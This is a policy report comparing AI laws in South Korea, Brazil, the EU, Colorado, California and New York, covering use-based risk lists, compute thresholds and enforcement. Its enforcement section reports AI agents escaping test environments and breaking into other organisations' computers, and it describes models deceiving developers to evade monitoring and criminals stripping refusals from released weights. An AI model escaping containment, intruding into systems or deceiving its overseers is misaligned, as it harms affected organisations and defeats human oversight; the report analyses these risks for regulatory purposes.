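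Suppose a small group wants to spread a pathogen and asks a chatbot how to fix a failed experiment. The group will ignore any duty on users, so the reply about criminals holds in this case. But it doesn't follow that the developer is the only party worth regulating. Controls of the kind Howard proposed, such as customer checks at companies that make DNA to order, work even if the group uses a model from a developer that no regulator can reach.

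The third example is a power company that connects an AI agent to its control room. Nobody here is a criminal, so the reply does not apply. The company can limit what the agent may do and keep a person in charge, but the agent may have a hidden tendency that appears only in rare conditions, and the company cannot test for it. The company therefore needs the developer's test results as well as its own safeguards. A rule that covered only the developer or only the company would leave part of the problem with a party that cannot solve it.

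In the fourth, a developer publishes a model's weights, and a criminal downloads them and removes the model's refusals. Duties on the developer can prevent this only if they apply before release, because afterwards the developer cannot monitor users or take back the copies. A law that applies only after a harmful use can punish the criminal if the police find him, but it cannot take back the copies either.

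Ng's comparison with the motor fails here. A bomb builder could get a similar motor from many other suppliers, and the motor does not supply the knowledge to build a bomb. A sufficiently capable model might provide knowledge that the builder could not easily get elsewhere. Determining whether a particular model provides such uplift requires a test, because neither its training compute nor its list of intended uses is enough to show it.

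## Use-case tiers in Korea, Brazil and the revised EU law, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, less than three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, two more legislatures approved AI bills built mainly on lists of sensitive uses. Brazil's Senate passed its bill on 10 December, and South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. The Korean law took effect in January 2026. In the middle of that year, the Brazilian bill was still in the lower house, and the EU postponed the duties attached to its own list.

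### High-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's Act and its enforcement decree, which supplies the details, have applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Andrew Eichen sees the law as part of an international turn towards risk-based regulation, following the EU and Colorado. The Act has separate rules for high-impact AI, very large "high-performance" systems and generative AI. Makers of generative AI mostly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output.

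A system is high-impact if it meets two conditions. It must operate in a listed field, and it must be able to seriously affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. The Act names ten fields:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- healthcare provision
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions with a major effect on individuals, such as hiring and lending
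- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
- student assessment up to the end of secondary school

An eleventh entry lets the government add other fields by presidential decree, according to CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. A new field must have a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights, but it need not resemble the other ten. In principle, the government could therefore list AI that assists with laboratory biology without asking the National Assembly. The European Commission could not, because it can add uses only within the eight areas that EU legislators chose.

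Because of the second condition, a company cannot tell from the list alone whether its system qualifies. Under the decree, it must consider the field, the effect on basic rights, and how severe and frequent the harm could be. This is closer to the German Data Ethics Commission's 2019 scoring than to the EU's Annex III, although the Korean criteria apply only to systems in a listed field.

The CV-ranking tool from the earlier sections seems to qualify as high-impact AI, since the law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples of high-impact fields. But officials have read the category much more narrowly. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors, where decisions made without human intervention could affect people's rights or safety. When the law took effect, the government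 said no domestic service belonged in the category. It expected that vehicles at level 4 or above, which drive themselves without a person ready to take over, might qualify later.

On that reading, the tool would leave the category if a recruiter made the final decision, even if she almost always followed the ranking. The law's main use-case tier would also have been empty on its first day. Banks and employers in Korea already use AI in lending and hiring, which the statute names, so the tier would be empty mainly because of how officials interpret the test. An empty tier would not necessarily be a mistake if the most sensitive uses had not yet been automated there.

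### The duties and who has them

Articles 33 to 35 of the Korean law set out the duties for high-impact AI. Under Article 33, a company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer before it sells the system. In the EU, a provider makes its own assessment, and the authorities may disagree later.

Article 34 requires a plan for managing risks and, as far as technically possible, a way to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the other main duties as a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and records of the measures taken to make the system safe and trustworthy. Article 35 is weaker, because a company must only "make efforts" to assess the AI's effect on basic rights before building high-impact AI into a product or service. Public bodies must favour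 products that have had such an assessment, so companies that sell to the government have a commercial reason to do one.

These duties fall on businesses that develop AI and on businesses that offer products or services using somebody else's AI. English summaries often call the second group "deployers", but that word has a different meaning in EU law. An employer that buys the CV-ranking tool to choose its own staff is a deployer in the EU and has its own duties. In Korea, the employer would normally be a user, someone who receives an AI product or service, and Korean law protects users and places few duties on them.

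The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. It applies to a few failures, such as not telling users about the AI or ignoring an order to correct a violation. A company that neglected its Article 34 duties would therefore be fined only if it also disobeyed the ministry's order. The government has postponed all fines for at least a year, and officials told Asia News Network that they might extend the delay depending on international standards and market conditions.

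### Is 10^26 FLOP enough?

Article 32 covers high-performance AI, a category that does not depend on use. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. Cooley gives the threshold as a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP. (The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* calls this a number of operations per second, but it is a total for the whole of training.)

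Exceeding the compute threshold does not seem to be enough to bring a system under the rule. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the ministry's draft safety notice combined the threshold with risk-based criteria. If those criteria apply, the ministry must still judge whether each system above 10^26 FLOP is dangerous enough to regulate. This would reduce the number of harmless systems in the class, but it would also remove the main advantage of a compute threshold, that developers can tell in advance whether the rule covers them.

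It is also unclear whether any system qualifies. While the decree was still a draft in 2025, the government said that no domestic or foreign model met the standard, though it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily. But Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took several times 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is uncertain because xAI does not publish its training details. If it is right, either the government was mistaken or it was already counting more than compute.

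The Stimson Center points out that a system can belong to both Korean classes. A very large model that controls driverless lorries, for example, would be subject to both sets of duties. The EU also has a compute threshold for models, which is ten times lower than Korea's. Asia News Network omits it when contrasting Korea's compute rule with an EU approach focused on particular applications.

### Too broad and too narrow

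Some critics of Korea's law want less regulation, while others want more. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the law's definitions are broad enough to cover ordinary tools. It calls the compute threshold blunt and wants regulators to look at how systems perform instead of demanding reports about process. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) asked the ministry for more precise definitions and objected to how the draft decree would decide which systems are high-impact.

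Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, complained that the law does too little for people affected by AI decisions. The "users" it protects are often hospitals, banks and public bodies, and a rejected job applicant does not count as a user. The law also bans no practices, unlike the EU's Act.

The government has said that no domestic service was high-impact, which is hard to reconcile with the objection that the law covers ordinary tools. Industry can still reasonably complain about uncertainty, since the statute is broad and officials could interpret it more strictly next year without amending it. The civil society groups face the same uncertainty because their protection depends on a ministry that must also promote the AI industry.

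### Brazil's excessive-risk and high-risk tiers

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 follows the EU's structure more closely. It classifies systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights, and the Senate approved it by a voice vote after receiving almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

The top tier is excessive risk, and the bill bans the systems in it. They include systems intended to:

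- induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights
- exploit people's vulnerabilities
- predict crimes from someone's personality or past behaviour
- produce or spread child sexual abuse material
- score citizens for access to public services in an illegitimate or disproportionate way

Brazil's bill also bans autonomous weapons and live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for certain police work. The EU AI Act does not ban autonomous weapons. Brazil's ban on them may have little effect, because the bill exempts systems developed and used only for national defence.

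The high-risk tier lists about a dozen uses. Many also appear in the EU's list, including recruitment, student selection, emergency calls, justice, policing and migration. Others would fall under the EU's product rules, such as medical diagnosis and driverless vehicles. Some entries have conditions. Software that helps run a power or water network, for instance, counts only if it poses a relevant risk to people's physical safety or to essential services. Companies would have to test high-risk systems, keep records, arrange human oversight and assess the effects on fundamental rights. People affected by a decision could ask for an explanation, challenge the decision and request a human review.

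An earlier draft's high-risk list also included the algorithms that large online platforms use to recommend content. Senators removed them before the vote to win opposition support, although the evidence about the algorithms had not changed. An official who measured risk directly could also give in to pressure, but would have to explain why the measurement had changed.

The bill treats general-purpose AI differently from the EU Act. A developer of a general-purpose or generative system must make a preliminary assessment of its expected risk, taking into account its reasonably expected uses. The developer must also consider whether the system poses systemic risk, which the bill defines in terms of significant negative effects on individual and social fundamental rights. If it does, the developer must test the system and document foreseeable risks before selling it, record any risks it could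 not reduce, and publish a summary of the training data.

That definition includes neither a compute threshold nor a comparison with the most advanced models. A cheap, efficient model could therefore pose systemic risk in Brazil while staying below the compute threshold at which the EU presumes it. The modest language model that gives older applicants lower scores across 12,000 employers would fit the Brazilian definition much better than the European one. But without a number to check, the developer has to predict how people will use the model, a task that Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought too difficult when the EU Council proposed something similar in 2022. A developer that expects only ordinary uses could easily overlook a dangerous ability that few customers would ask about.

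### The dispute over Brazil's lists

Most of the argument in Brazil has been about who controls the lists. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 digital rights organisations, devotes a whole briefing to them. The text drafted by the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, gave a new network of regulators the power to define the high-risk list in more detail and identify new high-risk uses. They would have to consider the likelihood and severity of harm to the people affected. Brasil de Fato describes a push to remove the power to add uses, and warns that good rules would achieve little if they applied to only some systems.

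That push would have left Brazil with a fixed list. In May 2026 the rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies planned instead to leave the classification to regulators. This would let Brazil respond faster to new uses and let each regulator use its knowledge of its own sector. A health regulator probably knows better than a senator which diagnostic tools are dangerous. But companies would not know their duties until the regulators had finished, and people harmed by a use that a regulator left out could not point to a list in the statute. Lobbyists would still try to shape the list, but at more agencies and with less public attention.

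In mid-2026 the bill was still before a special committee chaired by Luisa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to Chambers. Members of Congress had also introduced a rival proposal, Bill 762/2026. CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, asked the Chamber in 2026 to leave enough time between the rapporteur's new text and the final vote for different sectors to take part.

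Brazilians elected a new Congress in October 2026, and its members take their seats in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the new Congress, but a special committee is dissolved. If the Chamber has not voted by then, new members could reconsider who writes the list, more than two years after the Senate decided it.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

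The EU already had a list in law by then, but the duties attached to it did not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to start. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

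The delay resulted from the product safety model. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest.

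The final regulation sets fixed dates for the duties to begin, as A&O Shearman (2026) notes. An earlier plan would have tied the start to the Commission's judgement that companies were ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, since the dates no longer depend on the standards. Fixed dates give companies and the public more certainty, but the duties could still begin before the standards are ready, the problem that led to the postponement.

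The regulation also affects systems already on sale. If the software company releases its CV-ranking tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to it unless the company significantly changes its design after 2 December. The recitals apply this test to each type and model, so the company could presumably keep selling the same version to new employers. It might put off a redesign that would make the rankings fairer, because those duties would then apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but most employers are private.

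The rules for general-purpose models kept to their schedule. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. The newer part of the Act, based on capability, has therefore come into operation more than two years before the list of high-risk uses that the Commission proposed in 2021. One reason is that the model rules did not have to wait for standards. The Commission has not requested any for models, and developers can use the code of practice instead.

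### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the high-risk category by 2 February 2026. The Commission released a draft on 19 May. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that companies got the detailed guidance they had asked for in the same week that the deadlines moved. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 June, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* later gave the closing date as 23 July.

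Lawyers were still calling the guidelines a draft in mid-November, for example in Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to finish them by year's end. Even a final version would not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In the draft, the European Commission treats human review differently from the Korean government. The part on listed uses states that only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under an entry on the list. A person who checks the output does not change that purpose. Human involvement can matter afterwards, when a provider claims one of the four exemptions, but only as evidence that the system's task is minor. The CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk in the EU whether or not a recruiter checks its output, whereas in Korea the recruiter's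 review may take it out of the high-impact class.

The European position is safer, because a busy recruiter with 400 applications is unlikely to question many of the rankings. However, a careful employer's system stays in the high-risk class even when people exercise real judgement over its output. The Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk, which seems right. If oversight could remove a system from the class, nobody would have a legal duty to check whether the oversight worked.

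### Several agents, one system

Companies increasingly build software from several AI agents that pass work to one another. A use-based test could fail for these systems because each agent's task may look harmless on its own. Suppose the software company replaces its CV-ranking tool with three agents. One extracts qualifications and dates from each CV, another compares them with the job description, and the last sends interview invitations to the closest matches. The first agent's work might qualify as a narrow procedural task, and the last agent only sends emails.

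Under the draft, assessors must treat the three agents as a single system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Together they decide who gets an interview, so the whole system is high-risk, and the first agent loses any exemption it might have had alone. Another agent that only books meeting rooms would stay outside that system if it was genuinely separable and did not influence the decisions.

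The rule applies to linked agents "as long as" they serve a high-risk purpose together. This closes an obvious loophole, but the rule still depends on a purpose that somebody intended. If a company tells a group of agents to reduce staff costs, they might start ranking employees for dismissal without being configured to do so. The company could then argue that it never intended a listed use. The authorities might answer that the use was foreseeable, but they would then be relying on what the agents could do rather than on any declared purpose.

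### Declaring a purpose for a general system

The draft's rule on broadly marketed tools raises the same problem for a single system. Under the rule, a system presented as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The European Commission adds that this applies especially when the system's abilities make such uses feasible and easy to foresee.

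That addition makes capability relevant to a test of purpose. Two providers might each advertise a chatbot as an assistant for every task at work. One chatbot can read and rank a thousand CVs, while the other cannot keep track of more than one page. Only the first is likely to be used for recruitment, so the case for treating it as high-risk is stronger, even though both providers have declared the same purpose.

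The rule also makes what counts as misuse depend on the provider's wording, even when the chatbot's abilities and the employer's likely behaviour stay the same. Ranking CVs is part of the first chatbot's purpose if its provider says nothing about recruitment, but becomes misuse if the provider clearly rules recruitment out in all its materials.

Most providers of general assistants would probably respond by rewriting their materials to exclude the listed uses, and would stop advertising to recruiters. Few would try to meet the high-risk requirements for every listed use, because they would have to show that their data and accuracy are good enough for hiring, marking exams, assessing asylum claims and many other tasks. An employer that used one of these assistants to rank applicants despite the exclusion would take on the provider's duties, even though it could not retrain the model.

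The draft is still an improvement on the Council's 2022 text, under which a sentence in the instructions could exempt a provider that acted in good faith. A company can no longer exclude recruitment in its terms while its advertisements show recruiters using the product. But the rule mainly makes marketing more honest, and it gives employers and applicants no assurance about the model.

The entry on elections uses a different test, covering AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. EPD (2026), an organisation that works on democracy, points out that the draft leaves out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against such influence. It also leaves out general recommendation systems that include political content, although the Commission concedes that they could affect political opinions. EPD notes that the draft interprets influence broadly, so a system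 intended to influence votes can qualify whether or not it succeeds. An ordinary feed that shifts many votes by accident would fall outside the entry.

Whether a general chatbot falls under the elections entry depends on its safeguards, while the general rule depends on the provider's description. Testers can check whether a chatbot refuses to write thousands of targeted messages about a candidate, which they cannot learn from its terms of service. Testing safeguards therefore seems a better way to classify general systems, though the draft does not explain how strong the safeguards must be.

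### A ban that combines use and capability

The EU regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also includes a more developed version of this idea. Its new bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the law in two situations.

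In the simpler situation, the system's intended purpose is to generate such material, as with an app that its maker advertises for undressing people in photographs. The other situation covers general image tools. The system's design, training or capabilities must make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes. The provider must also lack reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent the result and correct misuse, so capability alone is not enough for a violation.

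An image generator's stated purpose, such as advertising, will not protect its provider if users can repeatedly get it to undress a real person with a few ordinary instructions. The provider would need measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering the results and detecting abuse. William Fry expects that a provider relying only on its contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

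A provider's compliance lasts only until users find a reliable way around the filter, and the same is true of the post-safeguard scores in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. That may be acceptable for intimate images, because the provider can repair the filter and the authorities can act against the provider, but a week of failed safeguards could be too long if the model can help someone with a pathogen.

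The bans nevertheless show that European lawmakers can regulate a foreseeable misuse of a general system without waiting for the provider to declare it. They could do this because anyone can see whether a tool has produced a prohibited image, whereas judging whether a chatbot's answer would help build a weapon takes expert knowledge and often a controlled trial.

### Colorado replaces its high-risk law

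Colorado had passed the most comprehensive American law of this kind, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people in areas including employment, education, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers would also have needed risk management programmes and impact assessments.

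None of these duties took effect. Legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and had been trying to revise the law since it was signed, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the earlier law. The new law drops the "high-risk" label and covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

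Colorado's new law still regulates decisions about people but drops the most demanding duties. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists no requirement in it for impact assessments or risk management programmes. The employer with the CV-ranking tool would still have to tell applicants about it, but this law would no longer require the employer to check the tool for bias before using it.

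Colorado's new law also limits a developer's liability to uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If a developer sold a general chatbot without mentioning recruitment, and an employer used it to reject applicants unlawfully, that omission would help protect the developer. Both laws take the developer's intent into account, but the EU's draft guidelines would produce nearly the opposite result. They would treat the same chatbot as high-risk if the developer advertised it for every kind of task, even without mentioning recruitment.

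### Who changes a list, and how quickly

The four laws give very different people the power to add a use.

| Law or bill | List approved | Status of the main duties | Who can add a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | From December 2027 and August 2028 | Commission within eight areas; Parliament and Council beyond them |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | In force since January 2026, fines postponed | Government, by presidential decree |
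| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Senate only, December 2024 | Bill still in the Chamber in mid-2026 | Regulators, under the Senate's text |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Repealed before they took effect | State legislature |

In principle, Korea can add fields fastest, because its government can do so without a vote in the National Assembly. This speed matters less if officials then decide that nothing in the new fields qualifies. The EU's arrangement gives elected legislators more control over the scope of the law, but adding anything outside the eight areas is slow.

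Unforeseen uses have caused little of the delay in applying the lists so far. Recruitment was in the Commission's White Paper in 2020, in its proposal in 2021, and later in the Korean, Brazilian and Colorado texts. Yet the European duties for recruitment tools will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal. Most of the recent delay came from missing standards, unprepared authorities and disagreements about cost, which a more flexible list would not have solved.

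The EU's bans on intimate and abusive images are the best evidence of how the law handles new uses. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal, in November 2025, did not contain these bans. Parliament and the Council added them after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people around the turn of the year. The bans applied within twelve months, which is quick for EU legislation, but legislators acted after the harm had become public, when victims could describe it and the images were easy to find. This procedure can limit a harm that happens many times to many people, but it offers much less protection against an event so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

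## Capability categories in law and in company decisions, 2025 to 2026

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not specify which dangers to look for or how much risk is too much. The safety and security chapter of the Commission's code of practice addresses both questions. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duty took effect. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the chapter. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

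Signing the code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

### Four named risks and a search for others

Signatories must always consider four "specified systemic risks":

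- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):* enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon much easier to build or much more destructive
- *Loss of control:* people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- *Cyber offence:* enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
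- *Harmful manipulation:* enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

None of the four depends on the model's intended purpose. A signatory must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. The signatory then considers how each risk might arise, using long lists of capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and features of the model's surroundings. The last list includes the number of users and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, so the search covers much of the context that critics of capability rules want regulators to consider.

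Under the Act's definition, a risk found in this way counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer can discard much of what this broad search finds. For example, "discriminatory bias" is on the code's list of propensities, so a careful developer would notice if its model gave older applicants lower scores across 12,000 employers. The developer could still use the definition to exclude the problem.

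The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks. The Commission apparently expects developers to take these threats seriously, but developers have more freedom in how they assess them than in how they assess the four named risks.

### How a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable

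For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how harm could occur, collects outside evidence, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the results with risk tiers it has already defined. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also include propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above those the model has reached. For risks other than the four named ones, a signatory can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

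In its framework, the signatory must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate gives the signatory a reason to prepare safeguards before it needs them.

Suppose a developer defines its second tier for biological weapons by a laboratory exercise with harmless materials. A model reaches the tier if it helps novices complete 40% of the steps. In tests of a new model, novices complete 36%. The code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the developer has set the margin at 5 percentage points, it must treat the model as having reached the second tier and add that tier's safeguards before release. (These numbers are invented, and the code does not prescribe any.)

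A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. Before release, the signatory must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified.

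This procedure resembles the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to estimate risk but base most decisions on capability. The code does not settle how much risk society should accept. CSET notes that developers choose their own level, but says that defining it in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. That is only partly true, because a signatory could still raise a limit between one model and the next by updating its framework. It would have to explain the change in writing and send the new version to the AI Office, and the Commission could object.

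### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

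The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with developers the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. This approach is sensible while a regulator is still learning how the largest models work, but it depends on expert staff. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

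The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said a formal investigation was a possible next step, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. On 4 December Bloomberg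 reported that both companies were expected to face investigations, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to such escapes, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this doubt. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

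The official's position makes sense as policy, because an escaped agent can do the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. The Act's text gives the position less support, because it excludes testing before a model is placed on the market, and a model that escapes during such testing has not yet been offered to customers. The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale, since Article 55 expressly includes risks from development. The code's signatories have also promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

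### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

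- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

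This definition excludes several serious harms. Two unconnected attacks that each cause $600 million in damage do not qualify, because neither exceeds $1 billion. Manipulating an election would not normally qualify either. The cyberattack entry is narrower than the EU code's, because it covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the entry does not seem to cover the harm, even if he could not have carried out the attack alone. The EU code covers that case because its test is whether the model makes attacks easier for malicious actors.

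SB 53 does not list dangerous capabilities. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators merged an earlier definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must therefore decide which abilities could lead to the harms in the statute and where to set their thresholds.

#### Who is covered

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

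Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, including its intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report such risks.

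Large developers must also publish a framework that explains their thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors, and they must follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue.

The penalty also depends on somebody finding the violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The companies do send the state documents, but they write those documents themselves.

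#### Models used only by their developers

SB 53 applies directly to models that a company uses internally and has not sold. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively in its own work. It must also cover the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

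SB 53 gives a few state officials confidential information about models that classification by intended purpose could miss. The law does not require a company to stop using a model that performs badly in an assessment. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

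New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses much the same tests for models and companies as California's law and differs mainly in how the state supervises developers. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, large developers must register with the state, and repeat violations carry fines of up to $3 million. Illinois' SB 315 also requires independent audits of large developers, which California and New York do not. Audits address part of ARI's complaint because an auditor can compare what a company does with what it has published.

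### Regulating the company

SB 53's revenue test classifies companies rather than models, so two equally dangerous models can fall under different rules. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models are equally good at finding software flaws. One company earned $600 million last year, and the other earned $50 million but has raised $3 billion from investors. Only the first must publish a framework and report on internal use, although the second may be just as able to pay for safety work.

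Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal for entity-based regulation would treat these two companies more consistently. It would cover companies that spend more than a set amount on advanced AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, regardless of their revenue or the compute used for a particular model. If the second company spent most of its investors' money on this work in a year, the rules would cover it before it had sold anything.

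There are good reasons to regulate the company. Its managers decide who can access the model weights, how much freedom to give an agent and whether to delay a release, and these decisions affect all its models. A company also outlasts its models, which it may replace within months. Financial regulators already supervise a bank as an institution, including its management and reserves, rather than approving each loan.

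The most obvious difficulty with a $1 billion rule is that it would miss small developers. DeepSeek showed with V3 that a capable model can be cheap to train, though the company's yearly research spending was certainly higher than the cost of one training run. A group that adapts somebody else's published model might spend far less, as might a university laboratory that builds a specialised tool for designing proteins. California's legislators acknowledged a similar gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require more legislation.

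A spending rule can also cover the wrong large companies, such as a carmaker that might spend $1 billion a year on driverless vehicles without building anything that could help with a weapon. Regulators would have to define "advanced" research, and companies could dispute the accounting or divide the work among affiliates. SB 53 reduces the problem of affiliates by counting their revenue together, and a spending rule could combine their spending in the same way.

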